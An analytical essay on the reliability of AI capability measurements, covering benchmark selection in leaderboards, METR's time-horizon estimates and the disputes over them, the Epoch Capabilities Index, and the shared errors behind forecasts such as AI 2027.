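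Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many variants a developer could have tested in secret before its published lead stops being credible. On a fixed test, variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so each extra variant adds less than a full new chance at a high score. They calculate that 27 variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike the variants are. This correction applies less to Arena, where each variant faces different voters with different requests.

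Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no hidden variants. Secret testing therefore hardly matters for most neighbours on that list, because their order was already unreliable.

### Which tests developers advertise

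Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, including the 38.5% that appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

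Developers disagree about what the popular tests measure. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Industry also writes many of the tests. Companies employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these. A company that wants to test a new ability may have to build the test itself, but it can also decide not to publish the test if its model does badly.

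Humanity's Last Exam was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year, despite FutureHouse's audit. More than 60% of its mentions came after the audit, in a little under half the year, so its use did not fall.

None of this proves that developers hide bad results, since announcements don't show which tests a company ran and left out. Companies also need different tests for different products, such as video models and programming assistants. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selection by comparing models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their estimated ability on benchmarks that none of those developers report. Models should look better on the reported benchmarks if developers tuned for them or picked flattering ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

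That is useful evidence against a large, industry-wide distortion, but the method could miss ordinary cherry-picking. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if at least one leading developer had published a score on it. If OpenAI publishes its score on test A and hides its score on test B, while Google does the opposite, both tests count as reported and the comparison doesn't detect either company's selection.

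Outsiders could detect more selective reporting if they ran the same tests as the developers, but they seldom do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. For 180 combinations with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers had supplied none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had supplied about a sixth of them.

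### How a fragmented field produces a few famous numbers

Developers advertise 231 benchmarks, but the public hears about only a handful of numbers because the same few tests recur across announcements. Suppose each of eleven developers reports three tests that everyone uses and ten that nobody else does. Together they report 113 tests, 97% of which have a single user, while the three common tests appear in all eleven announcements. The real figures are less extreme, but the pattern is the same. A developer wants a few common scores to show that it has caught up with its rivals, and some unusual ones to show what is special about its model.

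Fragmentation also makes the famous numbers more useful. A buyer who reads two announcements may find only three or four tests in common, and will look for a single scale that covers both models. Arena's rating and capability indexes provide one. Even Baack and colleagues, who document the fragmentation, chose their eleven developers partly by Arena performance.

A publisher that runs all its own tests, as Artificial Analysis does, stops developers from leaving out a bad score. But any index has to leave out most of the available benchmarks, and a different selection could put a different model first. Readers can check for this only if the publisher chose the tests before seeing the scores, or publishes the result of each test so that others can combine them differently.

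## The METR time horizon: how uncertain one famous number is

METR publishes the code and data behind its time-horizon chart, so outsiders can redo the calculation with different assumptions. Several outsiders and METR's own staff have done so. Most of these checks find roughly the same growth rate since 2019 as METR did. They cast much more doubt on the figures for individual models, whose true horizons could easily be half or twice what METR reports.

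### How METR calculates a horizon

METR measures tasks by length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any one of them, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. The time skilled people need for a task also strongly predicted whether a model succeeded at it.

Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six take people only seconds. The 157 tasks in software, machine learning and security take from about a minute to 30 hours, and five research tasks take a working day or more.

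To time the tasks, METR hires engineers with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions as the model. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives very long times less influence than an ordinary average. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long rather than five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead.

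Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts a task's length into a chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR estimates h and b for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The log-odds fall by the slope b each time the task length doubles.

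An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. Then 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, and 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 1 hour. The same curve gives the model a 35% chance of completing a ten-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a twenty-hour one. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon would still be 5 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 1.9 hours.

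METR plots the models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples of its tasks and of the models' attempts and recalculates the horizon each time. The intervals therefore reflect chance in which tasks METR included, but not error in the human times.

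### Why METR has several doubling times

In its original paper, in March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and got these doubling times.

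| Models released | Original test | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting date makes more difference than the version. At the fastest of these rates, task length would grow 17-fold in a year.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. On the new test, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

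By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what even the larger test could measure, and METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the newest models. This lies between METR's earlier figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it continues a fast recent trend.

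The results on judgement were weaker. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers have improved their models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This is harder when nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

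### The dispute over the human times

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique in Transformer, calls those times "awful". METR had 286 successful timings, about three per task, for the 97 medium-length and long tasks in the original test that came from its main collection. It found the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and many of the engineers did several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise to "humans" from so few people with so much in common.

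Witkin also objects that METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. The scheme may have slowed people down, but the incentive is less one-sided than Witkin suggests, because METR added a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest person on each task. If a task took four hours on average and the rate was $75, the speed bonus was worth about $300. An engineer who finished an hour sooner would lose $75 but earn more on average if this raised the chance of winning the speed bonus by more than 25 percentage points. That is plausible with only three or so competitors, and someone who finishes early may be able to start another paid task.

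The critique cites a result from METR's own appendix. The engineers who maintain METR's code solved some real problems from it 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors did. A task that METR counts as five hours long might therefore take someone who knows the project one hour or less. METR's comparison with a new hire is reasonable, since the model is also new to the project, but a company can't treat a five-hour horizon as five hours of its experienced staff's time.

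Many readers told Witkin that none of this matters much, because the errors affect all the models equally. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long. Correcting the error would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Models would reach any given length 2.3 doublings later than METR's chart shows, a delay of about 16 months if horizons double every seven months.

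Witkin replies that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, because a specialist might finish a long task much faster but couldn't save much time on a very short one. Correcting for this would reduce the time estimates most for the longest tasks and lengthen the doubling time.

The logic is right, but the size of the effect depends heavily on where the error lies. Suppose METR timed one-minute tasks correctly but overstated the length of 16-hour tasks fivefold, with the error growing steadily in between. METR would then count 9.9 doublings between one minute and 16 hours when there were really 7.6, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about nine months. If the whole error instead arose between one hour and 16 hours, METR would count four doublings when there were really 1.7, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be nine and a half.

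The long-run trend could therefore hold despite a large error in the long tasks, while the recent acceleration might not. Such an error is a real possibility, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, reports in a January 2026 note for METR that Tom Cunningham had raised the same problem inside the organisation.

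Other errors would make METR's estimate of growth too low. METR watched recordings of 50 timing sessions and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly cites this as evidence that the times are inflated, but it inflates the times for short tasks most, which would make growth look slower than it is.

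Witkin's other main worry is that models may have seen the answers to some tasks in training. Witkin estimated from the descriptions of task families that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection had public solutions. Alexander Barry of METR counted 34 public tasks out of 228 in version 1.1 and recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, or almost five hours of a twelve-hour horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry attributes the drop to the model being unusually good at optimisation problems, which a handful of the public tasks involve.

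### How far off a single horizon could be

Barry's March 2026 note tests many other choices in the calculation. The table applies the note's results to Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
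| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Between 10 and 11 hours |
| Correct for random error in the human times | About 8 hours, with anything from 5 to 12 possible |

In the second row, the model's estimated time horizon falls by three hours even though the model does better. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. If a model carelessly fails a few of them, the curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter overall, which raises the predicted success on very long tasks and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR's earlier mistake had a similar effect because its software penalised steep slopes.

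All the changes in the table shorten the horizon, but accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen it. An engineer who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish the task, yet METR ignores the attempt. Kwa's defence is that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The correction for random error lowers them by about 30%, so the two roughly cancel out.

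Witkin predicted that error bars for the human times would be "enormous" if METR ever calculated them. When ErnestScribbler did the calculation, the intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%, presumably because random errors in many different tasks tend to cancel, but an error that all the tasks share does not. If METR's engineers as a group were as unrepresentative as one engineer typically is of the rest, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. Adding more engineers from the same network would not reduce this error, so Witkin's complaint about recruiting through staff networks holds up well here.

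METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, contains every central figure in the table. Barry thinks the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the test, and the interval already allows for that. So METR has been fairly honest about how precise the number is, and the false precision comes mostly from readers who quote it without the interval.

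The 80% horizons are even less reliable. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could double them, and Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that they are off by an order of magnitude. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and explains that METR doesn't estimate it independently, because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. That the two horizons grow at similar rates is therefore weaker evidence for the trend than it seems.

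### How far the trend can be trusted

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is unsurprising because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so getting one end wrong by a factor of two adds or removes only one doubling. But these variations concern how to handle the human times. They don't settle which starting date to use, and METR's own figures differ by more than a factor of two depending on that date.

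ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data, because only METR has the data on who attempted which tasks. If stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, METR's long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from 26 models' results on all 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The time people spent reading instructions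 might be part of the reason, because it would make some easy tasks look longer than they are.

This mainly affects older models from GPT-4's generation and moves some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves for the strongest models barely change. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's does. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

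They also scored each model's ability from its passes and failures, on a scale with no units of time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's ranking of models and the regularity of their progress on its tasks therefore seem solid, but the conversion of that progress into hours is weaker.

Exponential growth in hours also does not mean exponential growth in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Doubling task length might be a huge step in ability in some parts of the range and a small one in others, and it was apparently a small one between 2 and 30 minutes.

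The data also can't determine how the trend will continue. Moss fitted four trend shapes to version 1.1, and all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Anyone who forecasts from the chart has to choose among them on other grounds.

### What a horizon means for real work

A manager can't hand over every task shorter than 12 hours to a model with a 12-hour horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task in the failing third won't help, but someone who uses a model regularly can learn which tasks it handles, so it may be more useful than one that fails unpredictably half the time.

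Some work needs success rates of 98% or more. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon, which is more than its entire test contains. The chart therefore provides no evidence about how long a task a model can complete almost every time.

It is also a poor guide to other fields. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. In some fields, task length may be the wrong measure. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model could do them, and Kwa doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by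 Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes a human poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of jobs.

The chart supports the claim that, on self-contained software tasks a program can grade, the task length leading models complete half the time has grown exponentially since 2019. That length has doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and probably faster since 2023. The chart also supports ranking a model with a 12-hour horizon above one with a 1-hour horizon. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20% ahead of the previous best, which rules out many of the comparisons people make when a new model is added. The chart can't support a claim that AI does a week of an employee's work, or a prediction of when it will.

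### Has anyone replicated it?

No other publisher appears to have repeated METR's measurement with its own software tasks and engineers. The reanalyses by Moss, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian all use METR's tasks and human completion times, so they check the statistics but not the raw measurements.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Witkin replies in Transformer that many of the human completion times there are annotators' guesses and that AI developers train their models hard for the same tests. Agreement between benchmarks with the same weaknesses is poor evidence that the weaknesses don't matter.

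The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to a replication. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks supports fast recent growth in that narrow field, but can't confirm the number of hours for any model on METR's chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three measures of progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

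*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. An alternative formula for how success declines as tasks take humans longer ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task, so they can't be compared directly with METR's.

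Data from inside the companies suggest much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

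The 33-fold gap is a strong reason not to use the chart as a guide to what AI can do in an ordinary research job, even at the companies that build it. It doesn't refute METR's measurements, because METR never measured those 26.7 hours, and the companies' work is much messier than METR's tasks. Employees may also give a model jobs that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. And METR itself has found gaps at least as large between fields.

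A direct replication would not cost very much. Having three engineers attempt each of the 26 long tasks that METR has not timed would take at least 624 hours of work, or about $47,000 at $75 an hour, and more with bonuses and failed attempts. METR would have to share private tasks with another organisation, which would have to recruit engineers from outside METR's network.

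## Methodological monoculture: when different numbers share the same errors

In a methodological monoculture, several publishers use the same methods, data or assumptions, so their numbers tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, several publishers use METR's results in their own numbers. When one of those numbers agrees with METR's chart, some of the agreement may come from the shared data.

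Monoculture is different from concentration, because twenty organisations could each publish an index based on the same five benchmarks, while a single organisation can use several methods. METR, for example, also runs randomised trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, and the first results were much less impressive than its chart.

### What five numbers are worth

Suppose n publishers estimate the same quantity, and the error in each estimate has a variance (average squared size) of s². If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error in the average of all n estimates has a variance of

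s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If five estimates have unrelated errors, r is 0 and their average has 0.2 times the variance of a single estimate. If r is 0.8, the average has 0.84 times that variance. Since 1/0.84 is about 1.2, the five estimates are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 8% instead of 55%.

Adding more publishers of the same kind would hardly help, because the variance would still be 0.8 even with infinitely many. Two publishers with unrelated errors would reduce it to 0.5.

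Nobody can calculate r for the headline numbers because the true values are unknown, but readers can look up which data each publisher uses.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives one score to each of 264 models, using results from 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI takes its method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

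expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. On the benchmark WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

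Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from how models perform, while METR infers it from how long people take.

Ho and colleagues developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind and two co-authors there. They concede that no single number can fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

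Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, which are mostly old, it relies on scores that developers reported. It acknowledges that developers may have cherry-picked those scores, and considers its own tests and the outside leaderboards a partial remedy. These don't correct for developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks, which Epoch AI says can lead it to overestimate some models.

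### Shared inputs

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, FrontierCode counts for 15% of the index, Terminal-Bench for 10% and a selection from Humanity's Last Exam for 10%. The ECI also includes versions of all three, so at least 35% of the Intelligence Index by weight overlaps with the ECI. Counting Terminal-Bench-Science, a separate test with a similar format, would bring the share to 50%.

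The overlap used to be larger. In June 2026, benchmarks from four families that are also in the ECI accounted for 54% of the weight in an earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Two indices that use the same benchmark can share some errors, but not necessarily all. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so a bad prompt on someone else's leaderboard wouldn't affect its scores. But training a model for Terminal-Bench will probably raise the model's score on both indices. A wrong reference answer in Humanity's Last Exam can also affect both, although Artificial Analysis uses only 1,000 of the questions and may have left out some of the faulty ones.

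Artificial Analysis also uses AI models to grade at least some of the work on tests that make up 45% of its index. For one of these tests, it uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own developer's models but doesn't help if all the judges overrate the same kind of bad answer.

The ECI's inputs also include METR's time horizons. One benchmark among 59 can't move the index much, but including it makes using the ECI to predict a model's time horizon slightly circular.

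### Converting index scores into hours

An ECI score of 155 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues looked for a way to express their scores as task lengths. They took the models that METR had already measured and fitted a line on about 60% of them, keeping the rest to check it. On the scale of their paper, where GPT-5 scored 2.65, the result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

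For GPT-5 this gives about three hours (181 minutes), while METR measured a little over two. The fit across models was good, with an R² of 0.85, higher than for most single benchmarks (median 0.62).

The formula turns small differences in score into large differences in time horizon. When the paper appeared, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a twofold difference in hours. The paper estimates that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Its main text converts this to a doubling time of about five months, but a footnote gives about four, which matches the formula.

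Epoch AI's rougher rule is that 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index. Benjamin Todd made a similar conversion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he inferred a time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the company's own version of the ECI. A converted figure can't serve as a second measurement to confirm METR's scale in hours, because the conversion comes from METR's results.

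### Forecasts that start from METR's numbers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group used two methods to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do an AI company's programming better and faster than its best engineers. One method extended METR's time-horizon trend and allowed each doubling to come sooner than the last. The other started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. METR also wrote RE-Bench, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) used it in the original time-horizon test, so both methods depended on METR's tasks.

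The group's later AI Futures Model still extrapolates the time horizon to estimate when AI will automate coding. Transformer quotes the group as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In January 2026, Cotra also started from METR's trend to forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Readers might count a forecast from METR and one from the AI Futures Project as two opinions, although the forecasts share a measure and a model.

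In November 2026 the group made its forecasts depend on METR in another way. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They probably split the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4.

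A speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date comes from a small and unusual part of the simulations, and the group discusses why the model was wrong.

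Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but these are not independent either. One method extrapolates a chart of staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, another combines that chart with the ECI, and a third extends a graph that Anthropic published about its own automation. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they call METR's report the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

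An error in METR's estimate would therefore also affect the forecast. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The same calculation as before would then put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

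Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a different objection, that METR's report on the automation of AI research contains no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and that part of the forecast depends on their model.

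The table shows where each number comes from and who uses it.

| Number | Made from | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | METR's tasks and human completion times | The ECI, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Model |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 59 benchmarks, including the time horizon | Converted time horizons, developers' own versions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine tests, at least three of them related to tests in the ECI | Rankings of new models |
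| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's method with Anthropic's scores | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Converted time horizons | ECI scores and a formula fitted to METR's results | Naam's comparison with company data |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's scores, interviews and internal data | The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 |

### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

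If the numbers in this chain share a large error, a measurement from outside the chain should disagree with them. One test of this is Naam's comparison of converted time horizons with research work inside OpenAI and Google, which gave ratios of 33 and 41 at 80% success. When Naam compared the companies' internal figures with the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

Naam gives larger ratios of 133 and 177 for the best model available on 1 September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they match the conversion to the model each company measured. If OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes in both comparisons, the matched estimate is 6.6 hours.

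OpenAI's data make the 12 minutes plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. Citing it, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% time horizon at a little over two hours. METR's formula then gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if the slope is 0.4, but about 28 minutes if it is 0.6. Naam's figure therefore requires the success rate to fall slowly as tasks get longer, with many failures even on short tasks. The Google ratio relies on Naam's reading of one document, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

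Fortune (2026) reported in September that people also had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. METR's test allows no such help, so a strictly matched comparison might show a larger gap.

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. But at 5 points per doubling, a 33-fold error would require the index to be wrong by about 25 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An error in the conversion rate is more plausible. For a model 20 points above GPT-5, 5 points per doubling gives a time horizon 16 times as long as GPT-5's, while 8 points per doubling makes it less than six times as long. An error of that size in the rate could account for a factor of nearly three.

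Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratios for the best available model are so much larger, but it could not explain the 33 and 41 if those compare like with like.

The objection that some of the employees' tasks are impossible is the strongest, because impossible tasks shorten an 80% time horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two thirds. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. Impossible tasks would also produce the many failures on short tasks that Naam's figure requires.

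METR's choice of tasks probably also explains part of the gap. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Researchers at OpenAI don't select their work that way.

Naam also reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is harder to interpret because researchers have been giving agents more complex tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If tasks of a given length are also getting harder, the internal figure will understate how much the models have improved.

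Impossible tasks and a wrong conversion rate could together account for a factor of 15, leaving a twofold gap, but only if both have the values assumed here. The comparison is weak evidence that the models are improving more slowly than METR found.

### What agreement between measures can prove

Defenders of the indices can point out that measures built in quite different ways often agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index made from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 AI model versions. The paper uses such scores to study how quickly a model loses value as better ones appear, and the two indices gave rates within 3% of each other. On both indices, models with higher scores also attracted more demand, which is useful evidence because it comes from outside the benchmarks.

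*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, also tried more than one scale, and two of its results kept their direction when it replaced the ECI with Arena's ratings or Artificial Analysis' index. The agreement with Arena's ratings is more informative because they come from human votes, and Epoch AI excludes such ratings from the ECI.

Two indices can correlate at 0.95 and still have large errors, if they share those errors. Each index's score combines the model's real ability, errors that both indices share, and errors specific to that index. A high correlation shows only that the index-specific errors are small. If developers train their models for tests of a certain kind, and both indices contain many such tests, the scores will rise together whether or not the models have become more useful. Newer models also tend to beat older ones on almost any test,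 so a sample that covers several years will easily produce a high correlation.

For this reason, the evidence is much better for rankings than for changes in the speed of progress. Both the ECI and the time horizon show faster progress from 2024. Lewis suggests in *General capability* that a common flaw in measurement might explain this, in which case neither measure confirms the other. Both measures use many tasks that a computer can check, and developers began to train heavily on such tasks at about that time.

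Pretraining loss, a different kind of measure, also shows an acceleration. It measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to carry out tasks, so it doesn't depend on passing or failing a test. In November 2026, METR's analysis of OpenAI's data found a sharp improvement that year. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the improvement is real, but the new pace may not last.

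### Measures that disagree

Comparisons with *AI 2027* vary widely depending on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November their group judged AI's effect on research speed to be five months ahead of the scenario. In Naam's data, the tasks that AI can handle at work are less than a hundredth as long as in the scenario. All three findings could be true because they concern different things, but a person who saw only one would get a misleading idea of how the forecast had done.

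Some conflicting claims rely on the same data. Anthropic's version of the ECI showed an unusually large jump for Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's scores compared with Epoch AI's. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the trend on the ECI, citing a graph by Naam. But Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the graph was a different reading of the company's numbers, not a second test of the model.

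METR's trials with programmers provide a more independent comparison. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used models from early 2025, even though the time horizon was rising quickly. A model's ability to pass benchmark tasks evidently did not mean it would save experts time on familiar projects. METR reports that more recent models speed developers up, so both methods now show change in the same direction, though not necessarily of the same size.

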